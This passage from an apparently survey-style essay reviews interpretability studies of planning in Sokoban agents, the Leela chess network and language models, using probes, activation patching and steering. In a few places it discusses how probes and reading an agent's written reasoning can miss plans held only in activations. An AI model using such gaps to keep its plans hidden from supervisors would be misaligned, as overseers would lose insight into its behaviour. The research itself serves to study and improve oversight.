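Editing the channels that pick out the next move worked about 99% of the time, but this result is less informative because those channels sit just before the output. Taufeeque and colleagues say the probes scored lower because they give weight to channels that merely accompany the plan. The difference is clear for the agent, but for boxes it is hardly larger than the uncertainty of about two points on each figure. The agent's channels score lower than the boxes' channels because they matter only when the agent is not pushing anything. This may also be why Bush and colleagues had much more success in levels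 where the agent only had to walk somewhere.

The account of the kernels also led to a repair that a researcher who had only trained a probe would have had no reason to try. The network trained on 10 × 10 boards, and on much larger ones its plans fade before they reach their targets. As a rough illustration, suppose each square passes on 80% of its activity. After 30 squares, about 0.1% is left (0.8³⁰). Kernels 1.2 times as strong would pass on 96% per square and leave 29%. At 1.4 times, activity would grow by 12% per square and reach 30 times its original strength. In the real network, scaling up the kernels that update the memory allowed the agent to solve a 40 × 40 level on which it had failed. The paper's main text gives the factor as 1.4, but its appendix reports success at 1.2 and shows the plan at 1.4 stuck in a loop, with chaotic activity elsewhere.

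Four more networks, trained from different random starting points, developed similar channels and kernels. But Taufeeque and colleagues still cannot explain when the agent switches from one box to another, or why moving an obstacle slightly sometimes changes the plan.

### Predicting the next five moves

If plans explain behaviour, reading them should help predict it. Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained four kinds of Sokoban agent and tried to predict their next five moves, counting a prediction as correct only if all five were right. Two, MuZero and Thinker, plan explicitly by trying out moves in a learned model of the game. The other two are a DRC agent and IMPALA, a model-free agent with no memory.

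For MuZero, a predictor given only the board and the current action was right 40% of the time. With access to MuZero's plan, it was right 87% of the time. The DRC agent's internal activity brought only a moderate improvement, and so did IMPALA's. This can be consistent with a probe that predicts box movements 50 steps ahead, because the probe predicts the direction in which a box will leave each square but not when, while predicting five moves in a row requires their order. How the agent orders its moves when it switches between boxes remains unexplained. The agent that Chung and colleagues used had also trained for 25 million steps, compared with 2 billion for the one with the path channels.

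For the two agents without explicit plans, they also trained a separate model of the game and simulated the agent playing five steps ahead inside it. When the model was accurate, this predicted actions even better than reading the explicit planners' plans did. They then made accurate modelling harder by shrinking the model, making a quarter of the agent's moves fail at random, or displaying the agent in slightly wrong places. Simulation generally lost more accuracy than plan-reading did. An agent in a poor simulation encounters boards unlike any from its training and may behave strangely, whereas a plan can contain the right actions even if some details of its predicted board are wrong. However, this compares different agents, so it doesn't show that reading a DRC agent's plan would be more reliable than simulating that agent.

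In another test, the researchers painted a random square blue and tried to predict whether the agent would stand on it within five steps. The DRC agent's internal activity did not help at all, probably because the colour had no effect on reward and the network could ignore it. A supervisor could run into the same problem with a side effect that matters to people but does not affect the agent's reward, since even a perfectly readable plan might not include it.

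### A network shaped like the board

These results come from a network whose memory has a place for every square of the board, which makes a route easy to store and easy for researchers to find. This layout also helps the agent solve levels. When Guez and colleagues used a recurrent memory without it, the network solved only 74% of them. A language model has no such grid, so researchers' success in reading plans in Sokoban gives little reason to expect that a language model's plans, if it has any, would be as easy to read.

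Bush and colleagues also report signs of planning in other designs: a network without memory, a DRC that makes only one pass per move, and a DRC that plays Mini PacMan. Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, applied similar probes to Sokoban networks that also make a single pass per move. A network with two layers had a less complete plan at first than one with four, but it caught up over the next few moves and solved almost the same share of levels. The best two-layer network with memory solved 98% of test levels, while the best one that started afresh at every move solved 53%. Repeated passes are therefore not essential, as long as the network can go on planning while it acts. But all these networks process the board as a grid.

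Sokoban is also a favourable case because nothing in it happens at random, so one sequence of moves is a complete plan. On the waxed corridor floor, a robot that planned "right, right" would need a new plan whenever its wheels slipped, or a rule for each case. A label such as "the direction in which the agent will next leave this square" might then have no definite value when the agent decides, because the direction would depend on chance.

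### Is it search?

Bush and colleagues compare the network's procedure to a bidirectional search that extends several paths in parallel. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) define search more strictly, as generating several plans, evaluating the predicted outcome of each and selecting the one with the highest value. They found no representation of each plan's value, and the levels where extra time helped were not those where a standard search algorithm has to examine more positions. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search.

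Their later work found some of the missing parts. The extension kernels contain part of a model of how moves change positions, negative activity at walls marks moves that would fail, and alternative routes compete. The theorem by Richens and colleagues left open whether an agent uses its model of the environment to plan. In the Sokoban agent, some of the weights that extend the plan also hold part of such a model.

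Taufeeque and colleagues wrote two unfinished routes for the same box into the network's memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target. The network completed both and chose the longer one. When they left the longer route three squares short, the network chose the shorter one. It normally takes short routes because paths grow one square at a time and the shortest connects first. It doesn't seem to count the steps, even though each step reduces its reward.

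So the network forms plans and acts on them, and it evaluates them only by dropping blocked routes and keeping the one that establishes the strongest connection. That is enough to call it planning, but the network does not compare whole plans by their expected return. Anyone who assumed an ideal planner would therefore have predicted the wrong route in this experiment. Taufeeque and colleagues go further and call the network a mesa-optimiser, meaning a trained system that itself pursues a goal by internal reasoning. Whether it is one depends on how much evaluation the term requires.

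### Adapting tools made for classifiers

Probes, ablation and steering all came from work on other kinds of network, and each needed changes. Probes needed labels from later in the episode, and a baseline to show that the answer could not simply be read from the board. They also had to be too simple to compute a plan themselves. Arghal and colleagues, who look for plans in a language model agent, have their probe predict all the steps at once, because a probe that built on its own earlier predictions could supply structure that the network lacks. Ablation had to separate information held in the network's memory from what it had just computed. Steering had to continue from move to move, and researchers measured success by the agent's route through the level instead of by a single output. In language models, *Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes plans that a probe can detect from those that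 activation patching shows to affect the output.

Bush and colleagues did not use saliency maps because interpreting them can be subjective. The maps would also have shown only which parts of the board mattered, while the planned route is in the network's memory.

Knowing what to look for may be the hardest part to carry over from classifiers, which come with a list of labels. Nothing in Sokoban specifies that a plan should consist of directions attached to squares. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, gave a group of AI agents a trained network and the question that Bush and colleagues had asked, but not the answer. On average, the agents recovered 75.8% of the original findings. They did best at probing, had more trouble with interventions, and did not discover that the network plans from both ends. Other AI research systems recovered between 6%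 and 19%, apparently because they chose unsuitable probe targets early on.

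## Does finding look-ahead inside a network settle what it will do? The chess evidence

The Sokoban network usually follows the plan that researchers can read inside it, but other networks may not. A computation can be present in a network, and affect its output, without determining what the network does. Suppose a network is choosing between a sacrifice and a quiet move that would otherwise have equal raw scores. Look-ahead adds 3 to the sacrifice's score, and a learned preference for safe moves adds 4 to the quiet move's. The sacrifice then has a probability of 27%. Removing the look-ahead lowers that to 2%, which is a large causal effect. But the network ranks the quiet move first in both cases, while anyone who knew only about the look-ahead would have predicted the sacrifice.

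Researchers reported look-ahead in a strong chess network in 2024. Later work found thousands of positions where the network ranks the winning move first at an intermediate layer but then plays a different move.

### A network with a place for every square

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that combines a neural network with a search through possible lines of play. The network has a policy output, which ranks moves, and a value output, which estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. The studies below mostly turn off the search and take the policy's top-ranked move after a single forward pass, so any look-ahead has to happen inside the network. The network still plays well without search. A bot using only the policy of a slightly smaller version reached a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

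The Leela network is a transformer, the design behind most language models. It keeps a running vector for each of the 64 squares, as a language model does for each token. Each of its 15 layers has 24 attention heads, which move information between squares. Each head uses a table of 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights that set how much each square receives from every square. The score for a move depends only on the final vectors of the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands.

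Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, guessed that the network also stores information about future moves on the squares those moves involve, so they knew which squares to examine. In one of their puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn has to capture it, and White mates by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead, its choice of the knight move should depend on its activity at h4.

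### Finding the follow-up move

They started from 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning move and a known best line. They discarded puzzles that a much smaller network could solve, since those might not need look-ahead. They also discarded puzzles that Leela got wrong and puzzles where the opponent's reply was not obvious, which left about 22,500.

Activation patching needs a second board position to take activity from. Jenner and colleagues generated many small changes to each position, such as adding a pawn or moving a piece. They kept changes that pushed Leela's probability for the right move below 10% but hardly affected a smaller, weaker network. Leela's response to these changes is more likely to involve look-ahead than its response to an obvious new threat, which would affect the weaker network too.

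They then patched one square in one layer, replacing its activity, and measured the drop in the log odds of the right move, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the move's probability. In layer 10, patching the square where the follow-up move lands lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability from 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the one where the first move lands, lowered them by only 0.55, enough to go from 50% to 37%. In the knight puzzle, the altered square mattered most in the early layers, h4 in the middle layers and g6 in the late ones.

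So information seems to travel from the follow-up's square to the first move's square. One attention head, L12H12, carries much of it. Jenner and colleagues zeroed the one entry in this head that links those two squares, out of about 1.5 million attention entries in the network. This cut the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than zeroing the head's other 4,095 entries together. Other heads connect squares that a knight, bishop or rook could move between. In 60% of the puzzles with longer lines, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 when information was blocked from leaving the follow-up's square through the heads for the type of piece landing there. For a rook landing on h4, this blocks information about what it would attack from there.

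Finally, they trained a probe modelled on that head. It gives each square y the score

score(y) = (U hᵧ) · (V h₁) + c

where hᵧ is the activity at square y, h₁ is the activity at the square where the first move lands, and U, V and c are learned. The highest-scoring square is the predicted destination of the follow-up. A similar step finds the square the piece comes from. The probe read the move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on a copy of the network with random weights.

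This is strong evidence of look-ahead in these puzzles, but Jenner and colleagues do not claim that Leela looks ahead in every position. Their filtering also favoured sacrifices. In 83% of the puzzles they kept, up from 47% before filtering, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the player's first move, often because it captures the piece that moved there. In the other 17%, the effects were generally weaker, and the special entry in L12H12 mattered less than the rest of the head.

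### Longer lines and alternative lines

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves of a line, counting both players' moves. Patching the fifth move's square affected the output in most kinds of puzzle. The seventh move seems close to the limit of the network's look-ahead, because patching its square had little effect and a probe for it did only slightly better than on a random network. The mechanism also varies with the position. Head L12H12 matters more when the line ends in checkmate, and L12H17, in the same layer, matters more otherwise.

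Cruz also looked for positions where Leela gives each of two first moves a substantial probability. Of about four million puzzles, 609 met the conditions. Patching the square where one line's first move lands made the other line's first move more likely, and patching the square where its follow-up move lands often did the same. So more than one future line can affect Leela's output.

It is less clear that the network compares the two lines. Move probabilities sum to 1, so anything that lowers the probability of one of two leading moves tends to raise the other's. The same result would appear if the network scored each line separately and compared them only when converting the scores into probabilities. L12H12 did seem to process the two lines independently.

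In some puzzles, Cruz noticed that this head still linked the squares of the winning line when Leela preferred a different move.

### Solved in the middle, lost at the end

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found that the right move often ranks first at an intermediate layer of the network but drops in later layers. They adapted the logit lens because each of Leela's layers rescales the running activity. They set the contributions of all later layers to zero, kept the rescaling, and passed the activity for all 64 squares through the policy output. The lens is usually applied to one token position at a time in a language model, but in Leela it includes everything the policy output would normally use.

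To check that these readings were meaningful, they had the policies from each layer (numbered 0 to 14) play chess against one another. The rating rose from 351 before layer 0 to 993 after layer 5, then rose slowly to 1,117 after layer 11. It jumped to 1,670 after layer 13 and 2,268 for the full network.

They next applied filters like those of Jenner and colleagues to the Lichess puzzles, but kept the puzzles where the correct first move ranks first at some intermediate layer and not in the output. They also required the full network to give each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% once the correct first move has been played. This left 8,648 "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solves.

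In one of them, Black can capture on f1 with the queen, giving check, and mate on the next move. These are the probabilities of that capture and of the move the network prefers, a retreat of the queen to c8:

| Read after | Queen takes f1 | Queen to c8 |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 45.7% | 0.02% |
| Layer 11 | 60.3% | 0.06% |
| Layer 12 | 88.3% | 0.07% |
| Layer 13 | 30.6% | 2.4% |
| Layer 14 (output) | 5.8% | 37.0% |

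The word "forgotten" may overstate what the network had worked out. The capture already ranks first after layer 0, probably because early layers favour captures in general, so a move can rank first without any look-ahead. Because there are so many layers to check, some puzzles will also count as solved at an intermediate layer by luck.

Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the earlier tests on the forgotten puzzles. Patching the follow-up's square again had an unusually large effect in the middle and late layers. The probe predicted the follow-up with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. In the queen puzzle, zeroing the one entry in L12H12 lowered the capture's final probability from 5.8% to 1.0%, so look-ahead still supported a move the network didn't choose.

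To test whether the right move depended on look-ahead, they took 2,068 puzzles in which patching showed look-ahead and the right move still ranked first after layer 13. Zeroing the entry in L12H12 displaced the right move from first place in 29.9% of them. Also zeroing the matching entry in a second head raised this to 44.4%, compared with 7.5% when they zeroed the strongest other entry in each head. The 29.9% and 44.4% are lower bounds on how often the move depended on look-ahead, because the information can take other routes, but the experiment does not show that look-ahead was necessary in the remaining 55.6%.

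The network drops the right move very late. In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, that move still ranks first after the last step that moves information between squares, which leaves a feed-forward step that processes each square separately. Sandmann and colleagues also saw forgetting in several other Leela networks, but ran their causal tests on only one network.

### Do the value output and the policy disagree?

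For each forgotten puzzle, the researchers played the right move and the policy's top move, then ran the network again on each resulting position. In 97.0% of these puzzles, the value output gave a better chance of winning after the right move. Because this comparison uses the later positions, it doesn't show that the network contradicts itself on the original one. In the queen puzzle, the estimated chance of winning is 99.8% after the capture and 0.3% after the retreat. On the original position it is only 1.4%, so the value output, like the policy, fails to detect the mate from there.

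The averages show the same pattern. The estimated chance of winning is 21.6% on the original positions of forgotten puzzles, 63.0% on those of solved ones, and 75.6% in forgotten puzzles once the right move has been made. The low first figure follows from the policy, since the value of a position averages over the moves the policy would make:

V(s) = Σ π(m | s) · V(s after m)

The sum is over all legal moves m, with every value taken from the same player's perspective. For forgotten puzzles it is 23.0%, close to the 21.6% that the network outputs directly. The policy gives the right move an average probability of 16.9%, and the estimated chance of winning after that move is 75.7%, so it contributes 12.8 of the 23 percentage points. The value estimate is low largely because the policy puts most of its probability on other moves.

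Someone could avoid many of these mistakes by trying every move and picking the one that leads to the position with the best value. Jenner and colleagues note that this plays better than the policy alone. But this is a one-move search run outside the network. The network's ability to identify a won position after the move doesn't show that it had identified the win beforehand.

### Steering against caution

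The moves that Leela prefers in these puzzles suggest why it goes wrong. The winning line involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of them, and in 68.3% the network plays a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected a learned preference for safety. To measure it, they used hand-written formulas from Stockfish 8, an older chess program, that score things such as king safety and threats. For each layer they calculated how much its favoured moves would change a score c on average:

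Δc(layer) = Σ π(m | layer) · Δc(m)

In 10,000 positions from games between chess programs, the early and middle layers favoured moves that create threats. Later layers gave increasing weight to protecting the player's king and reducing the opponent's threats.

They then looked for the direction in the network's activity that most increases the preference for reducing the opponent's threats, and steered against it at layer 13:

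h′ = h − 0.5 · n · v

Here v is that direction, scaled to length 1, and n is the average size of the layer's activity. The researchers chose the layer and the strength using a general set of 10,000 puzzles. On that set, the network solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed and failed 129 it had previously solved. The same setting recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, which were not used to choose it. Random directions did much worse.

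The result supports the idea that caution overrides the right move, but the 71.7% does not measure how often this happens. In 98.3% of forgotten puzzles, the right move is a capture, a check or a sacrifice, so anything that makes the network more aggressive will recover some of them. The same steering also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved, where there was no earlier answer to restore. Sandmann and colleagues checked whether their directions merely promote captures, checks and sacrifices. Directions that track these moves did tend to steer better, but the directions for threats and for the opponent's king steered better than that tendency would predict. Their account is also supported by the effect of steering towards aggression at layer 2, which recovered 240 forgotten puzzles. About three quarters of the improvement appeared only in the final layer, as expected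 if steering weakens an override there. They have not worked out how the network implements the caution.

The rating difference between layer 13 and the full network implies that the full network would score about 97% against layer 13. The last layer's changes therefore usually help, and caution is not generally a fault.

It also doesn't seem that training asked for the wrong move. Leela's policy learns to match how often a search visits each move. At each step, the search follows the move with the highest

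Q(s, m) + k · P(m) · √N / (1 + N(m))

where Q is the average value found so far after move m, P is the policy's probability for it, N(m) counts visits to it, N counts visits to all moves, and k sets how much weight the policy gets. A move that the policy considers unlikely gets few visits at first, but if the positions after it turn out to be good, Q brings the search back. When the researchers ran this search on the forgotten puzzles, 93.1% of visits went to the right move on average. Training would have corrected the network if such positions had come up often enough. With enough search the full program finds these moves too, though it needs more than it would with the policy from layer 13.

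### Look-ahead, search and heuristics

The program's search tries out alternatives and compares their results, but this does not show that the network does anything similar in a single pass. The experiments support different conclusions about whether the network uses look-ahead, search or heuristics.

The patching results, the zeroed attention entry and the probe all support look-ahead, because activity representing a particular future move affects the present one. Search would also require the network to compare several lines by where they lead. Cruz's alternative lines are the nearest evidence, but they don't show that comparison. A better test would leave both lines in place, change how good the outcome of one is, and see whether the network becomes more or less likely to choose that line accordingly.

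A heuristic is a rule applied to the present board, such as "captures are good" or "keep the king safe". The readings from early layers and the steering results both suggest that heuristics strongly influence Leela's moves. Heuristics might even explain some of what looks like look-ahead. For example, "a rook can reach a square from which it attacks a trapped king" describes the present board but also implies a future move. Cruz says the experiments can't definitively separate true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. Information moves between the squares of successive moves, which makes a purely static pattern less likely but doesn't rule one out.

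### From puzzles to ordinary positions

Jenner and colleagues had a good reason to leave out the puzzles that Leela fails. If the network was looking ahead along some other line, they wouldn't have known which moves to look for. But in every puzzle they kept, the network played the move that its look-ahead supported, so they couldn't measure how often it plays a different one. The forgotten puzzles make up 27% of the solved and forgotten puzzles combined. That figure doesn't apply to ordinary play, because both sets consist of hard tactical positions, many with sacrifices.

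Sandmann and colleagues report one result from ordinary games. Across 10,000 positions, the middle layers' ranking of moves has almost no correlation with the final ranking until around layer 12. A middle layer's top-ranked move is therefore a poor guide to what the network will play. But this result concerns the ranking of immediate moves and doesn't test look-ahead.

To settle whether look-ahead governs Leela's play, researchers would have to sample positions from its own games without selecting for difficulty or success. They could let the network choose the moves for both sides, then look for those moves in its earlier activity, just as the Sokoban researchers took their labels from what the agent later did. They would then edit the activity so the look-ahead favours a different move, and count how often the network plays it. A fall in log odds would not be enough, because the forgotten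 puzzles show such falls too. When researchers edited the Sokoban agent's plan for the boxes, its action usually changed to match.

The most informative positions would be ones where look-ahead and caution favour different moves, because when they agree, either one predicts the network's choice. If the network followed the edited look-ahead in nearly all of these positions, we could fairly say that look-ahead decides its moves. If it usually chose the cautious move, look-ahead would be only one influence among several. This test would be harder to run than the puzzle experiments because many ordinary positions have several good moves and no forced reply. The continuation the network plays may then be one of many, so a probe trained on it could fail even where the network does look ahead.

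## Do language models plan ahead and keep a map of their surroundings?

The chess and Sokoban networks can hold a plan only in their activations, but a language model can also write its plan out and read it back later. It learns first from text, where people have often done the planning already, and when it acts as an agent, it usually receives a description of its surroundings. It might therefore not need an internal plan or an internal map. Anyone who supervises an agent by reading what it writes would miss a plan held only in its activations.

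### Writing towards a rhyme

The best-known evidence that a language model chooses a word well before writing it comes from poetry. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The model could have written most of the second line before finding a rhyme, or it could have chosen "rabbit" first and written the line to fit.

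The researchers tested this with a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. Its features reproduce what a layer computes. Working backwards from "rabbit", they found features for "rabbit" and "habit" already active on the newline token, before the second line began. Suppressing both and adding a "green" feature from another poem changed the last word only when they did it at the newline.

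The planned word also shaped the words before it. The "rabbit" features promoted "like", and when the researchers suppressed them, the model wrote a line that led to "habit" instead. In 25 randomly chosen poems, adding a feature for "rabbit" or "green" made the line end with that word 70% of the time. As in Sokoban, editing a planned step changed the steps before it. But Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their transcoder may have missed some, or the model may not always plan.

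### Forward and backward planning

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, base a definition of planning on this experiment. A model plans a word if it has a representation of the word that causes it both to write the word later (forward planning) and to write a context that suits the word (backward planning). Being able to decode a future word isn't enough to show planning, because a probe could probably predict the next outputs of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a task that needs no plan.

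Their simplest test uses the unfinished sentence "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". The choice between "a" and "an" depends on a noun the model has not yet written. They tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The two smallest always chose "a", while the largest chose "an" in over 80% of the cases that required it. Features for "accountant" were active before the model wrote the article. Setting such features to zero made the models worse at choosing "an", and multiplying them by five corrected many of their mistakes. Multiplying the features also worked in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, which often failed without it, so they seem to have the beginnings of the same mechanism.

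Couplets require a longer plan, and Qwen-3 mostly writes them without one. Near the end of the second line, features that mark the approaching line end activate, and attention then brings in the rhyme sound from the first line. When Hanna and Ameisen steered the larger models towards a different sound at the end of the first line, the second line ended in the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time. But the words leading up to the new rhyme suited it no better than the original words did. The models therefore showed forward planning with little backward planning. The main exceptions were a few features that produced short lead-ins, such as "in the" before "night".

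Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) are more positive in *What's the plan?*. They steered 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters from one rhyme towards another by intervening at a single token near the end of the first line. Most models then produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed. They also deleted the first line and the last word of the second, and had each model fill in the missing word. Every model chose the right rhyme more often than chance, so even the smallest had written lines that led towards their endings. Maar and colleagues call implicit planning universal, though weaker in small models.

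The two studies set different standards. Maar and colleagues test whether a line makes its rhyme more likely than chance, while Hanna and Ameisen test whether a steered line suits the new rhyme better than the original line did. All the models Maar and colleagues tested respond to steering at the last word of the first line, but the next line has to rhyme with that word. Changing its representation is therefore close to giving the model a different word to rhyme with, and doesn't show that the model has chosen an ending before it starts the line.

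### A rhyme that is readable but not used

Intervening at the newline is a better test of whether the model has already chosen a rhyme. *Where's the Plan?* did this in three families of models with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, probes could read the coming rhyme from the activity at the newline. The researchers then replaced that activity with activity from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, up to 63% of lines switched to the other rhyme. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, almost none did, because these models still took the rhyme from the last word of the first line. A supervisor who relied on the probe alone would have concluded that all three models had planned the rhyme by the newline, but only Gemma used the information the probe found there.

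Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, found no sign that models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters plan a rhyme before writing the line. When Jacopin added a feature for a rhyme word at the newline in Gemma 2 2B, that word became the first word of the next line in 703 of 720 lines, but the change had no lasting effect on the rhyme. Jacopin then replaced all the activity at the newline, in every layer, with activity from a poem that differed only in the word to be rhymed. The rhyme switched in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the intervention.

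Jacopin suggests that models may need to be larger before they plan rhymes at the newline. But Maar and colleagues could steer a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters at the newline, while patching there had no effect on the Llama model with 70 billion. The design or training of each model family must therefore matter too, not only size.

### Beyond the end of the line

Rhyme is a special case because the first line already determines the sound that the rhyming line must end with. In ordinary text, the probes in *Where's the Plan?* did no better at predicting the word eight tokens ahead than a baseline that used only word frequency.

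Broader features of a text may be predictable further ahead. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, had four models write 2,000 stories. They labelled each important event by whether it changed a character's mind, a relationship or the story's world. Probes predicted the types of at least the next four events better than guesses based on how often each type occurred overall. However, they clearly beat predictors given only the text so far for just the next event. Much of the longer-range signal may therefore reflect what any reader could expect from the story. Steering towards more social events worked in one model, OLMo, but not in Gemma, even though the probes predicted future events best in Gemma.

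A model can also build a plan in its written reasoning. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a probe to predict a model's final answer from its internal activity while it was still reasoning. One task was to decide whether a digit occurs an odd or even number of times in a sequence. The probe's accuracy stayed near 50% until the model had counted the last digit, then rose above 90%. On easier questions, a rough signal of the answer appeared earlier. Xu and colleagues describe the models' planning horizon as "myopic". However, counting each digit in turn is itself a plan, and it gives the answer only at the end. The result shows that the model doesn't work out the answer in advance, but the model might still represent its upcoming steps.

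How far ahead a model represents its output also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much information a model's activity before answering shares with its activity while writing the answer. In an artificial grammar, most of this information concerned the next token. In path-finding, the shared information reached further ahead and covered correct paths that the model did not take.

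If a probe can identify the option a model chose, it may identify the unchosen one by elimination. Sion (2026) points out in *Before the Choice* that this could explain why a probe finds information about unchosen paths, even if the model doesn't compare alternatives. To rule out this shortcut, Sion constructed pairs of small symbolic worlds in which the choice stays the same and only the unchosen option that leads onwards differs. On these pairs, the probe scored 52.1%, where guessing gives 50%. Sion notes that this failure doesn't prove the information is absent.

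### A map read from the activations

An agent that moves around could also use a map. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how the psychologist Edward Tolman's rats learned a maze and could then take shortcuts they had never walked. It also reports that researchers disagree about whether language models have internal models of this kind. Yann LeCun, for example, argues that models that write one token at a time lack them in principle.

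Arghal and colleagues looked for a map inside a language model agent. They placed GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, in square grids with sides of 7 to 15 cells. They gave it the whole grid as text, with one token for each cell, and asked for the shortest route to a goal. The model reasoned briefly in writing, chose one of four moves and received the updated grid. The researchers varied the walls from none to a maze without loops.

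The agent's moves were first compared with those of an optimal route. The share of optimal moves fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest. Every move was optimal on grids without walls, compared with 66.6% in the mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference.

These results don't explain the agent's wrong moves. Suppose the corridor robot goes left when its charger is on the right. Researchers can't tell from its behaviour alone whether it has a different goal or represents the charger as on the left. If they could read its internal map, they could check whether going left would lead to the charger on that map. If so, the robot has a mistaken belief and may still be pursuing the charger. Otherwise, they would have to look for a different goal or a failure to plan the route.

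Arghal and colleagues read the agent's map from its activity at the end of the prompt, just before it started reasoning. They trained a probe to predict what a cell contained from this activity and the cell's coordinates. The predictions for all the cells form a map. On grids with 11 cells per side, a linear probe labelled 39.1% of cells correctly and a non-linear one 75.7%. The non-linear probe found the goal and the agent in most grids, but it often gave neighbouring cells the same label and missed many walls. Its best guesses for the positions of the goal and the agent were less than two steps off on average, even on the largest grids.

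This is evidence of an imprecise map, but the probe may have computed part of the map itself. It has millions of weights, while the Sokoban probes had only 160, and the prompt it draws on contains the entire grid.

### Does the agent act on this map?

If the decoded map matched the agent's beliefs, the agent's moves should fit it better than they fit the true grid. They fit it slightly worse. On average, 82.5% of moves were optimal on the decoded map and 86.9% on the true one. Combining the published figures shows roughly how the moves divide:

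| The move is optimal on | Grids of side 7 | Grids of side 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Both maps | 89% | 66% |
| The decoded map only | 1% | 13% |
| The true grid only | 9% | 13% |
| Neither | 1% | 8% |

Moves that are optimal only on the decoded map could result from mistaken beliefs. Across all sizes, these make up an average of 57.9% of the agent's wrong moves, which Arghal and colleagues take as a sign that many failures come from a poor map rather than a missing goal. But some of these matches must be coincidences, because if one or two of the four possible moves are optimal on a map, a random move will be optimal 25% to 50% of the time. Moves that are optimal only on the true grid suggest probe errors, because the agent seems to have had correct information that the probe didn't recover.

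Arghal and colleagues suspected that a single best guess hides the agent's uncertainty. When they allowed several likely positions for the agent and the goal, the decoded maps accounted for more moves than the true grid did. This fits their idea that the agent acts on a blurred map, but part of the improvement may come from the fact that allowing more positions can make more moves count as optimal.

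### From a rough plan to the next move

The researchers also trained a probe to predict the agent's next ten moves at once. Their best probe predicted the first move correctly 41.5% of the time from activity before the written reasoning and 66.5% from activity after it, compared with 25% for random guessing. For sequences of five or more moves, the activity before the reasoning was more informative, though the probe got all of the first five moves right only 7.3% of the time. Random guessing would do so 0.1% of the time, but that baseline is easy to beat because an agent crossing open floor often repeats its last move.

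The map also became harder to read, with accuracy falling from 75% before the reasoning to 60% afterwards. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model's activity from the layout and the longer route towards the next move. Some of the plan might also be stored in the written reasoning instead of the activations. Either way, the probe's accuracy is a poor measure of how much the model has decided. By the end of the reasoning, the model gives its chosen move a probability close to 1, but the probe gets that move wrong a third of the time.

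### A key with nothing to unlock

In another set of grids, the agent had to fetch a key to open a door on the way to the goal, and it always succeeded. The researchers then removed the door and left the key. The agent still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the useless key in 17% of them, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. When two routes were equally short and one contained a useless key, the agent collected the key in 67.3% of runs.

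Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games. The prompt may also contribute, because it explains how keys open doors and shows an example with both. If a decoded map showed a door across the route, the detour would come from a mistaken belief, but if it showed none, the key itself would seem to attract the agent. The map probe has no labels for keys or doors, so testing this would require a new probe.

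### Testing whether the map matters

The study covers one model in a setting where it hardly needs a map, because it sees the full grid at every step. Arghal and colleagues also tried hiding cells until the agent came near them. GPT-OSS-20B then walked into walls, retraced its steps and went towards known dead ends. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model that newer ones have since overtaken, also retraced its steps and went towards dead ends. The researchers therefore left this setting for later work, although an internal map would be most useful there.

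The experiments also provide little evidence that the agent uses the decoded map. The tests used activity patched in from grids where the agent or the goal had moved and a different move was correct. In 456 runs that patched a single layer, the agent's move never changed. Patching all layers changed the move, but only when done at the tokens describing the grid or just before the answer. Neither result shows that the map guides the move, because patching every layer at the grid's tokens is almost the same as showing the model a different grid, and patching every layer just before the answer may only transfer a finished decision.

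A better test would edit the map in the model's activations so that the probe places the goal in a different corner, while the prompt still shows it in the original one. Researchers would keep the edit in place during the written reasoning and the moves that follow, and compare its effect with that of random edits of the same size. If the agent went to the false goal, the map would be guiding its behaviour. If it went to the true goal, it might be taking the location directly from the prompt, as most of the models in *Where's the Plan?* took their rhyme from the first line, or it might have other copies of the map that the edit missed.

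Plans would need a similar test. Researchers could change only the fifth move of a decoded plan and see whether the agent changes its first four moves to prepare for it. An agent that did so would meet Hanna and Ameisen's condition for backward planning, applied to moves instead of words.

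## Do agents hold estimates of future reward, and do they act on them?

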